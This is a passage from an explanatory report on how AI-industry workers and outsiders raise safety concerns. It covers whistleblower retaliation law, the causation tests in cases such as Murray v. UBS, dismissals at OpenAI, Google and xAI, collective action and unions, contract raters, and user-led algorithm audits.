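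In California, the chatbot engineer's memo would have to describe a suspected breach of law, such as misleading advertising. Otherwise the claim could fail on the first part, whatever the company did next.

Anonymity complicates the second part. A hotline report protects the engineer only while the company doesn't know who made it, but the company can then argue that its managers couldn't have punished someone for a report they couldn't connect to anyone. California law helps a little by forbidding employers to punish people they believe have reported something or may do so, even if that belief is wrong. The engineer would still need evidence of the belief, such as a manager asking around about who had talked to compliance.

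Sometimes the manager who makes a dismissal does not know that the case against the employee is retaliatory. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's disclosures by building a false case that her work was poor. A second manager believed it and dismissed her in good faith. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the disclosures were the real reason for the dismissal. US courts have reached similar results when a biased supervisor steers a decision that someone else makes.

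Harm is usually the simplest part to prove, at least after a dismissal. Workers tend to start with timing when they try to show that their report caused the harm. If 5% of a company's engineers lose their jobs in a normal year, each engineer has about a 0.4% chance of losing theirs in a given month, so a dismissal within a month of a report looks suspicious. But among 1,000 engineers who report something, about four would lose their jobs within a month by coincidence, and all four would have reason to suspect retaliation.

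Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation under its general whistleblower law when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason. Other useful evidence includes a sudden change in how managers treat the worker, a departure from the company's usual procedure, or changing explanations for the dismissal.

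A worker who misses a filing deadline can lose a strong claim before anyone examines it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, gives workers 180 days to complain to the US Department of Labor.

### How strong the causal link must be

The leading US case on the contributing-factor test concerns Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS. SEC rules required his published research to reflect his own views, and he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. UBS said it was cutting staff because of financial difficulties. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS intended to retaliate.

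In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove retaliatory intent, only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A supervisor who bears no grudge, but removes the person who complained because it is easier to work without them, can therefore still break the law.

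In February 2025, 13 years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had let jurors find for him if his report merely tended to affect the decision to dismiss him. The report had to have actually contributed to that decision.

Other laws set different tests:

| Law | What the worker must show | What the employer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley; California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 | The report contributed to the punishment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway |
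| US federal law on complaints about workplace discrimination | The punishment would not have happened without the complaint | A legitimate reason, which the worker must then discredit |
| UK law on dismissal | The report was the only or main reason | Evidence of a different main reason |
| UK law on other harm to workers | The report had a material influence | Evidence of an unrelated reason |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A report, followed by harm | Proof that it acted on justified grounds |

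The choice of test matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the engineer proves that the report played some part in the dismissal, but the court thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The engineer loses under the federal discrimination test, because there is only a 40% chance that the report made the difference, but wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence, which US courts usually describe as meaning highly probable.

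### How employers rebut a claim

An employer's most persuasive evidence usually dates from before the complaint. A plan to close the whole team, or a written warning about missed deadlines, is hard to dismiss as an excuse if it already existed when the worker complained. The employer can also show that it gave the same treatment to people who hadn't complained.

Suppose the chatbot company cuts the ten of its 50 engineers with the lowest performance scores. The manager has marked the chatbot engineer down because of the report, and the deduction moves the engineer from 14th lowest to seventh lowest. The engineer therefore loses the job because of the report. If the engineer would have been eighth lowest even without the deduction, the company has a good defence, provided it can produce reliable scores from before the manager changed them.

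An employer may also object to how someone raised a concern. An engineer who reads colleagues' private messages to find evidence may have broken a rule that protects everyone. A court would then ask whether the company normally dismisses people for breaking that rule.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all wrote publicly about AI's dangers shortly before OpenAI dismissed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Balesni's post of 10 September, in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

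OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied in their open letter of 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a spokesperson then described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. On 9 October, the company publicly referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", as quoted in Welborn's *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (2026).

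OpenAI didn't directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken, so the reasons in this table come from the researchers' accounts of what the company told them. The last column lists evidence that could test those accounts.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact and tried to follow policies that were still changing | His messages to METR, and the rules in force on the day he sent each one |
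| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes | The IT request, the mailbox logs and her message to the executive |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material | Approvals from his managers, and the versions he shared |

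Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because each step should have left a dated record. A log showing that one message was opened once, briefly, would support her, while repeated searches of the executive's mailbox would support OpenAI.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. An oral reason is harder for a worker to challenge, since the company can later describe it differently. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found several violations by the three, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. That doesn't match what Korbak says he heard. The company's silence about details doesn't prove that its reason was false, though, because employers often avoid discussing individual investigations, partly for legal reasons.

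Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Anyone who values privacy might use that setting, as might someone leaking secrets, and it deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers. They say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt's recollection may now be some of the best evidence of whether they did.

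Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals contradict OpenAI's public promises. On 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included working with outside evaluators. This is fair criticism, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI acted, since a company can support sharing information through agreed channels and still punish people for going around them. It is harder to tell whether those channels were clear at the time. Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and they ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

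According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for slower AI development. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have dismissed hundreds of people if it wanted to punish employees for holding such views in public. But a company could still single out the few who were most active or best connected, so a court would want to compare the three with colleagues who had shared similar information but criticised the company less.

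Even a proven link might not give the researchers a legal claim, because California law doesn't clearly protect conversations with METR or posts about human extinction. Any warnings they gave to managers or board members might be a firmer basis for a claim. In their letter, the three researchers make recommendations about outside auditors, monitoring and openness, but don't allege that OpenAI broke a whistleblower law.

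The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. A court would ask similar questions, but it could also compel the company to produce its logs and messages.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed a launch

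In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive over alleged sexual discrimination. The executive had objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

A court could learn a great deal from the date of the male employee's complaint. OpenAI's account becomes more plausible if he complained before she opposed the launch, and hers becomes more plausible if someone asked him to complain afterwards. The date wouldn't be conclusive, because a real complaint can follow a protected report and a company can use an old complaint as an excuse. The court would also need to find out whether the investigators knew about her objections, whether they heard her side, and what OpenAI had done in comparable cases.

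Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, who have seen none of these records, but she might be able to prove it if she obtained them in a lawsuit. She would also have to show that her objections were protected, for example because she had warned that the product could break laws protecting children.

### The lawsuit against xAI

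Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) reports that he alleges xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about its chatbot, Grok. His concerns reportedly included misinformation, bias, security weaknesses and dangerous outputs. When the article appeared, xAI had not publicly addressed the specific allegations in detail, and no court had tested them.

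According to Reuters, Kim was due to discuss some of these concerns internally before his employment ended. The timing would help him prove retaliation if the people who dismissed him knew about that discussion, but it would show much less if they didn't know or had agreed on the dismissal before he asked for the discussion. The important records are the invitation, the list of people who received it, and the first message in which anyone proposed dismissing him.

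Kim's concerns may not all be protected. Biased answers might break a discrimination or consumer law, for instance, but misinformation may not be illegal.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

In Gebru's case, whether Google dismissed her at all has to be settled before causation. Brown recounts that in 2020 Google told her to withdraw her paper on large language models from a conference or remove the names of its Google authors, and that she refused to do either without a fuller explanation. She then set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, which she regards as a dismissal.

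Google said Gebru's paper had ignored relevant research and had reached its reviewers too late. AIWI notes that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising its treatment of women and minorities. A court judging these reasons would compare her paper with other employees' late submissions and read the exact wording of her conditions. US law protects complaints about discrimination more than research on AI's risks, so the email might have been a better basis for a claim than the paper.

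In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Gebru. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News outlets reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's departure.

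Both accounts could be partly right. Mitchell may have broken a security rule while gathering evidence, and Google may have treated her more harshly because of what she was looking for. Under a contributing-factor test, Google would have to show that it would have dismissed another manager who had copied the same files for some other purpose.

### How common retaliation is

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Employees exposed only about one in six of the frauds, so the 82% figure is based on a few dozen people at most.

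That rate may be too high for ordinary reports, since these employees had exposed major frauds and whistleblowers who stayed anonymous were more likely to escape punishment. It also relies on the employees' own accounts. But like Beri and Baker's figure, it leaves out people whose employers silenced them altogether, and it misses subtler harm such as a lost promotion.

Surveys cover more everyday complaints. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The rise is probably too large to come only from managers becoming more vindictive. Changes in the survey, its sample or working life during the pandemic may explain part of it.

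Survey respondents can also mistake an ordinary disappointment for punishment, which would make the rate too high. But a survey of employed people can miss those who lost their jobs over a report and haven't found another. Neither source measures retaliation at AI developers, where reports often concern risks that may be legal and that colleagues may sincerely disagree about.

### How retaliation claims fare

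Workers who took retaliation claims to the US Department of Labor have often lost. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Workers won 3.6% of the decisions at the initial stage and 6.5% of those on appeal. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it, to the workers' disadvantage.

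Officials can reject a true claim because the worker missed the deadline, or because the law didn't cover the employer or the kind of problem reported, so these win rates don't show that 96% of the claims were false. The rates also leave out settlements. If 100 workers file claims, 20 settle, three win and 77 lose, the win rate among decided claims is under 4%, but 23 workers have received something. Some of those settlements may be very small, and employers may pay them just to avoid legal costs, so counting them all as victories would exaggerate how well workers do.

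Moberly's figures are two decades old, and *Murray* may since have made Sarbanes-Oxley claims easier to win. Few AI safety claims have reached a final decision, so applying his percentages to someone in Kim's position would be unwise.

Winning a legal case may not restore a career. Krupski won both legal cases he brought, but AIWI reports that he received about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed.

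### Which records would help the chatbot engineer

Suppose the engineer reports the 18-point gap and loses the job a month later. These invented events would leave useful evidence:

| When | Event | Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the report | The manager praises the engineer's work | Annual review | Poor performance was not an existing concern |
| Day 1 | The engineer reports the gap and the misleading advertising plan | Dated report and list of recipients | Protected disclosure and knowledge |
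| Day 3 | The manager writes that the report could sink the launch | Email | Knowledge and a possible motive |
| Day 9 | The manager removes the engineer from launch meetings | Calendar notice | Harm, and a change in treatment |
| Day 20 | The manager criticises the engineer's "negativity" | New review | A possible link to the report |
| Day 30 | The company dismisses the engineer in a round of job cuts | Termination letter and selection scores | Harm, and whether the company would have done it anyway |

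The dismissal falls well within California's 90-day period, so the company would have to explain it. The manager could say that "negativity" referred to rudeness in meetings, not to the test. Testimony from colleagues who attended those meetings could then be as important as the documents.

Most of these records belong on company systems, and the engineer will probably lose access to them on the day of the dismissal. Keeping one's own contract, payslips and termination letter at home is usually safe. The engineer can also keep a private timeline of dates, names and what people said, leaving out test results and other confidential information. The timeline wouldn't prove much by itself, but a lawyer could use it to work out which emails and calendar entries to demand.

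Current and former employees in California can ask for a copy of their personnel file, which the employer must normally provide within 30 days. A lawyer can ask the company in writing to preserve the selection scores, messages and access logs. If a lawsuit follows, the company has to hand over relevant documents, including ones the engineer never saw.

Employees who copy confidential files to protect themselves can damage a good claim. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employee who feared losing her job had copied confidential company documents and taken them home. Her employer learned of this only after dismissing her. The US Supreme Court let her age-discrimination claim continue, but ruled that misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal could limit her compensation and would usually prevent her from getting her job back.

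The engineer also shouldn't secretly record the manager, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. It's safer for the engineer to send a short email after the meeting, stating what the manager decided and asking for corrections. If the manager doesn't reply, the engineer still has a dated account that the company had a chance to dispute.

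## Acting together: petitions, walkouts and unions

The engineer would be the only person named on the email recording the manager's decision. If all six people who have seen the test results sent it together, the company would have no single author to punish, and if it dismissed all six, it would lose everyone who knows how to repeat the test.

Acting together protects employees best when they make up a large share of the staff and are hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and 738 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. Altman returned within days. However, those employees had sympathetic investors and a job offer from Microsoft, and people who object to something their chief executive wants will rarely have either.

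People who start a protest also take a personal risk. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton helped organise a walkout by 20,000 Google workers in 2018. The next spring they wrote that Google was demoting or reassigning them in retaliation. Google denied it, and both left within months.

### The US right to act together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, with or without a union. *Employee Rights*, from the National Labor Relations Board, gives discussing safety concerns as an example. The act can also protect one employee who speaks for colleagues or tries to start group action. If an employer punishes people for this, the board can order it to reinstate them and repay lost wages, but can't fine it. Workers have six months to file a complaint.

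The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. A senior engineer who assigns and judges other people's work may count as a supervisor, whatever their job title. Suppose the six people who have seen the chatbot's results are a manager, a freelance tester and four employed engineers. Only the four engineers would have this protection. They might keep it if they spoke up for the freelancer, under a 2023 ruling described in *Group Activity to Aid Nonemployees Can Be Protected* (Shepherd, 2023). That ruling doesn't protect the freelancer, and a later board could reverse it.

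Crain (2024), in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*, explains that the right to act together generally covers complaints about wages, hours and working conditions. It typically doesn't cover attempts to change the "scope and direction" of the business, which the law leaves to managers. Employees can also lose protection by acting illegally or disloyally. Outside the areas that the law protects, most US employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

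Two older rulings could count against the chatbot team. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians whose leaflets attacked its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. In 2004 the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to the state, because they were acting for the residents rather than for themselves or their colleagues. On that reasoning, the Act might not protect engineers who act only to protect patients, although a whistleblower law could still cover a report to a regulator.

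The team's protection would therefore depend on what it asked for.

| Demand | Likely protection under the Act |
|---|---|
| Fewer test cases per day and no unpaid weekend work | Strong, because it concerns hours and workload |
| No punishment for reporting faults | Good, because discipline is a working condition |
| A right to refuse to approve the chatbot | Uncertain, because it concerns both the engineers' duties and the product |
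| A later launch | Weak |
| An end to sales to a particular customer | Weak |

A team of engineers that wants changes to its own work as well as to the product should say so, but the company could then claim that it punished the team for the demand the law doesn't protect.

A petition at Google in July 2026 had a much stronger claim to the Act's protection because it concerned job security, which is clearly a working condition. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders delivered it to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while more than 100 employees rallied outside. A letter about a military customer doesn't concern working conditions, and OnLabor, a labour-law blog, doubts that the Act protects campaigns with moral aims like that. California separately forbids employers to control their staff's political activity,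 which might help someone who protests outside working hours.

Employees also need a way to reach each other, and the company usually owns the obvious channels. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Walkout for Real Change says if protections are rolled back*, the walkout's organisers complained that Pichai had assured staff of his support while Google asked the NLRB to narrow workers' rights. Google had argued that employees should have no right to organise on work email, and described this as one of many possible legal defences. In December 2019, the board ruled in a case about a different company that employers can generally forbid organising on work email. More recently, according to Breese, Google deleted links to news articles about Project Nimbus from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on aggressive language. Staff planning a joint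 letter would be wise to use personal devices and accounts, and to keep confidential test results off them.

### How five campaigns ended

| Campaign | Demand | Size | Company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven letter, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage | About 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Defended the work, then published principles ruling out AI for weapons | Google didn't renew the contract |
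| Google walkout, November 2018 | End forced arbitration, report openly on harassment, put an employee representative on the board | 20,000 people | Publicly supported the walkout | Google ended forced arbitration for its employees, but gave them no board seat |
| Google, Project Nimbus sit-ins, April 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens of people | Dismissed about 50 | The contract continued |
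| Microsoft protests, 2025 | End sales to Israel's military | One or two people interrupting speeches, dozens occupying part of the campus | Dismissed at least six | Microsoft cut off some services to one military unit |
| Google, Pentagon letter, April 2026 | Reject a deal for classified military work | Over 600 signatures | Signed the deal | The deal went ahead |

The size of the protest explains part of this pattern. About 5% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed the Maven letter, compared with well under 1% for the Pentagon letter. Maven was also easier to give up, because the contract was small and Google could let it expire in 2019. The Nimbus contract, as Breese describes it, forbids Google and Amazon to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. Google would therefore have had to break the contract to meet the protesters' demand.

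Employees' bargaining power has also declined since 2018. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff blamed cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs. Meanwhile, turning down the Pentagon has become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar deals. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and on that basis ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. A Google executive could reasonably fear that treatment more than a few resignations, and could also argue that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use lawful technology.

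Even the success over Maven was temporary, because in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Employees had no contract that bound Google to the pledge. The end of forced arbitration helped them more, because it let them take disputes with Google to court.

### Dismissed protesters and the labour board

The NLRB came close to deciding whether the law protects employees who protest about their employer's customer. In late 2019, Google dismissed five employees who had criticised its conduct, including its use of an anti-union consultancy and its contracts with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said they had broken data-security rules. The board's lawyers disputed this for two of the five, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, in a complaint that accused Google of illegally spying on workers and then dismissing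 the pair (Fortune, 2020). Spiers had created a pop-up message that told colleagues about their labour rights.

The case was later expanded to include the other three, who had circulated a petition against the border contracts. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google's lawyer told the judge the company had dismissed them for opening highly confidential information. He added that even if Google had dismissed them for "protesting their choice of customers", it would not have broken the law.

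The cases settled before the judge ruled on that argument. Berland reached a settlement that the board approved in July 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and Google denied wrongdoing. The other four settled in March 2022, more than two years after losing their jobs. By then the judge had ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as privileged (Masmoudi, 2022). Both settlements were secret, so other employees did not learn what the claims were worth or whether the law would protect them. Spiers said that Google could fire anyone it liked if it was willing to fight in court.

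The Nimbus protesters gave Google a simpler reason to dismiss them by occupying offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Google Cloud's chief executive, on 16 April 2024. Police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and about 50 in all, and said they had illegally disrupted its business, according to The Washington Times (2024). The workers complained to the NLRB and asked for their jobs back. They said the protest was peaceful and directly connected to their working conditions, and that Google had also punished people who took no part in the sit-ins. Google maintained everyone it dismissed had been directly involved.

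Since 1939, the Supreme Court has allowed employers to dismiss workers who occupy the workplace, so anyone who refused to leave has a weak case whatever the protest was about. An employee who only stopped to watch has a better one, but would still need to connect Nimbus to the job, which may be difficult. Valerie Kuan, a Google software engineer at a later protest, told KQED that she hadn't worked on the projects, but that they affected all Google workers because the company was profiting from their labour. This is more a moral argument than a complaint about her working conditions. Google told KQED that the campaign's organisers "largely don't work at Google". For most of 2025, the NLRB also had too few members to decide cases.

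Microsoft gave similar reasons for its dismissals. In April 2025, Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted a speech at Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event to accuse the company of helping Israel's military kill civilians. Microsoft dismissed her and said she had aimed to cause "maximum disruption". In August it dismissed four more employees after protests on its campus, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. It cited safety concerns and serious breaches of policy.

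A month later, Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israel's military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Smith said a company review had found evidence supporting parts of that report. He credited the newspaper, not the protesters. The protests may have made the story harder to ignore, but the Guardian's documents and sources gave Microsoft something specific to investigate.

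One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage has always come from making a controversial project too costly to continue. But the disruption that raises the cost can also give the company a lawful reason to dismiss the protesters. Resigning en masse or refusing to renew contracts avoids that problem, but only people with other job offers can easily do either.

### Moderators, annotators and raters

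Contract workers also face the problem that their employer usually can't fix the product. Suppose a rater at an outsourcing firm notices that a health chatbot tells women with chest pain to rest. The rater can tell a team leader, who has no say over the launch, and the firm may lose money if work stops. The chatbot's developer could delay the launch but may never hear about the concern. If the rater complains about pay or stress instead, the developer can reply that the outsourcing firm is responsible for those.

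Sama, an American outsourcing company, employed people in Nairobi to work on contracts for OpenAI and Meta. In 2021 and 2022, its staff labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a safety filter for ChatGPT. They took home less than $2 an hour, and some reported lasting psychological harm. OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental-health support.

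Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts for Sama in 2019. TIME reported that he had moved from South Africa for the job and learned what he would be watching only after signing an NDA. After he tried to unionise his colleagues, Sama dismissed him, accusing him of bullying and coercing them and of endangering its relationship with Facebook. A firm that depends on a few large clients has reason to fear complaints that might reach them.

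Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022. In early 2023, Sama stopped moderating content and cut about 260 jobs. That March, 184 moderators brought another case, alleging that Sama had illegally dismissed them and that Meta's new contractor had refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it didn't employ the moderators or operate in Kenya. In September 2024, 18 months after the 184 moderators sued, Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta continue, deciding only that Meta could be sued in Kenya.

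About 150 workers who had handled material for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. It makes sense for them to organise across several contractors, because members of a union at a single contractor would lose their jobs if the client moved the work elsewhere.

American contract workers have run into similar obstacles. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, hired raters to judge and improve the answers of Google's Gemini and AI Overviews. Some told the Guardian in 2025 that their deadlines kept shrinking and that they had to assess medical answers without medical training. Google said the ratings were one of many sources of feedback and didn't directly affect its models.

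That September, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 raters during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers had complained to the NLRB that GlobalLogic dismissed them for speaking up. One dismissed rater said the company had blamed a slowdown in the project. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' working conditions.

These raters may have a stronger legal claim than the Google employees who protested against Nimbus, because pay is central to what the Act protects. But a contractor can say it cut jobs because a client reduced its orders, and that may be true. To hold Google liable, workers also have to prove that it is a joint employer, meaning that it shares control over their working conditions.

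YouTube Music workers employed in Texas by the contractor Cognizant voted 41–0 for a union in April 2023. The National Labor Relations Board decided that Google as well as Cognizant had to bargain with them, but Google contested the decision. In early 2024, while some of the workers were addressing Austin's city council, they learned that their jobs were over. Google said that the contract had simply ended.

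Contract workers at Accenture had more success by bargaining with Accenture alone. They began organising after the company asked them to handle obscene prompts for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Their agreement covers 25 people, guarantees remote work and bars Accenture from logging their keystrokes. Accenture can meet these terms without Google, but only Google could have changed what the chatbot's raters had to read.

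### Union efforts at AI developers

In London, staff at Google DeepMind will soon vote on whether to have a union, which would be the first at a frontier AI developer. About 300 of them moved to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) in 2025, after Google dropped its weapons pledge. In May 2026, 98% of the CWU members who voted backed a request for recognition. Recognition would oblige the company to bargain with the union. Nolan points out that DeepMind's other employees had no vote, so the 98% is a poor measure of support across the office.

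On 19 May, Google rejected the unions' request for recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The talks last 20 working days unless both sides extend them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If they fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

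Since a change in the law in April 2026, unions have needed only a simple majority of votes cast to win a ballot (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). Before then, they also needed the support of at least 40% of all the workers concerned. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff concerned at 1,200, and the organisers hope that more than half will vote. If 610 people vote and 310 say yes, the union wins, whereas the old rule would have required 480 yes votes. But managers would know that only about a quarter of the office had voted for the union, which could weaken its position in negotiations.

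The workers want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also lists demands for an independent ethics oversight body and a right for employees to refuse certain projects on moral grounds. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind says they can negotiate over hours and holiday but not over the contracts or technologies they work on. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), the company says the request it declined was to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

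DeepMind is largely right about what the law would force it to discuss, because imposed recognition covers only those three subjects. But the company could agree to discuss more, and employees could press it to do so by threatening to strike. British law protects strikes over the allocation of work more clearly than strikes over a company's choice of customers. A right to refuse military projects may therefore be a more realistic goal than cancelling the Pentagon deal. Employees with that right wouldn't have to do work they object to, but Google could give the work to someone else.

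The union's supporters think DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers, and say it has had no layoffs in years. They also want to organise soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Nolan reports that the wider campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Employees who support the union told Steinhorn that managers had seemed timid about opposing it since the publicity over Liguori's resignation, and that Google was looking at changing the lifetime non-disparagement clause in existing contracts.

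*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will also let another union, Prospect, recruit other staff in its UK offices now that unions have a legal right to enter workplaces.

Progress in the United States has been slower. Steinhorn cites government figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% in other industries. The Alphabet Workers Union, which began in 2021 with about 400 members, admits both employees and contractors. It can campaign and support complaints, but Google doesn't have to bargain with it because the NLRB hasn't recognised it as the representative of Alphabet's staff as a whole. OpenAI has no recognised union.

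A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are interested in organising, partly because they worry about company decisions that would concentrate power. The employee thinks that American staff care more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern could lead to a union. US law would then require the developer to bargain with the union over pay, hours and safety at work, but the developer could still refuse to negotiate over which models it trains or when it releases them.

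## Objecting from outside: users and independent testers

Users can't bargain with a developer over which models it releases, but they see how those models behave in situations the company didn't think to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people noticed a problem while using a system and then investigated it, often together and without expert knowledge.

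### What users notice that staff miss

Staff can only test for problems they think of. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After launch, the team learned that the software also labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. In another case, a user found that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in messages to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. A Persian speaker writing such a message would notice immediately, but few testers would think to try it.

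The best-known case began in 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague and the site's automatically cropped preview showed only him. Other users posted test pictures, checked each other's results and argued about the cause. Twitter had tested the cropping software for bias before using it, but not in the ways these users did. The company then ran a larger test, which found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. It later stopped cropping most pictures automatically.

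The users were right about race, but the result for women did not support an earlier complaint. A year before, people had said that the same software cut off women's heads, and a few striking pictures may have misled them about the general pattern. In a similar case, a technology entrepreneur reported in 2019 that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. The complaint was still useful, because only the regulator could demand the lending data.

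A couple using the health chatbot would face the same difficulty. Suppose they type identical heart-attack symptoms, changing only the patient's sex, and the chatbot still sends 88% of men and 70% of women to emergency care. They would see it send him but not her about 26% of the time. If it sent 79% of each sex, they would still see that result about 17% of the time, so they could learn very little from one comparison. They would need roughly 80 pairs, or 160 questions, for an 80% chance of showing that the gap wasn't luck.

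Users can share that work, and better tools can help them. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a system that shows the output of image generators side by side and found that the comparison helped users notice harms they would otherwise have overlooked. But a group of users can't try everything people might type, as *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) points out, and inventing harmful material is also a burden on testers.

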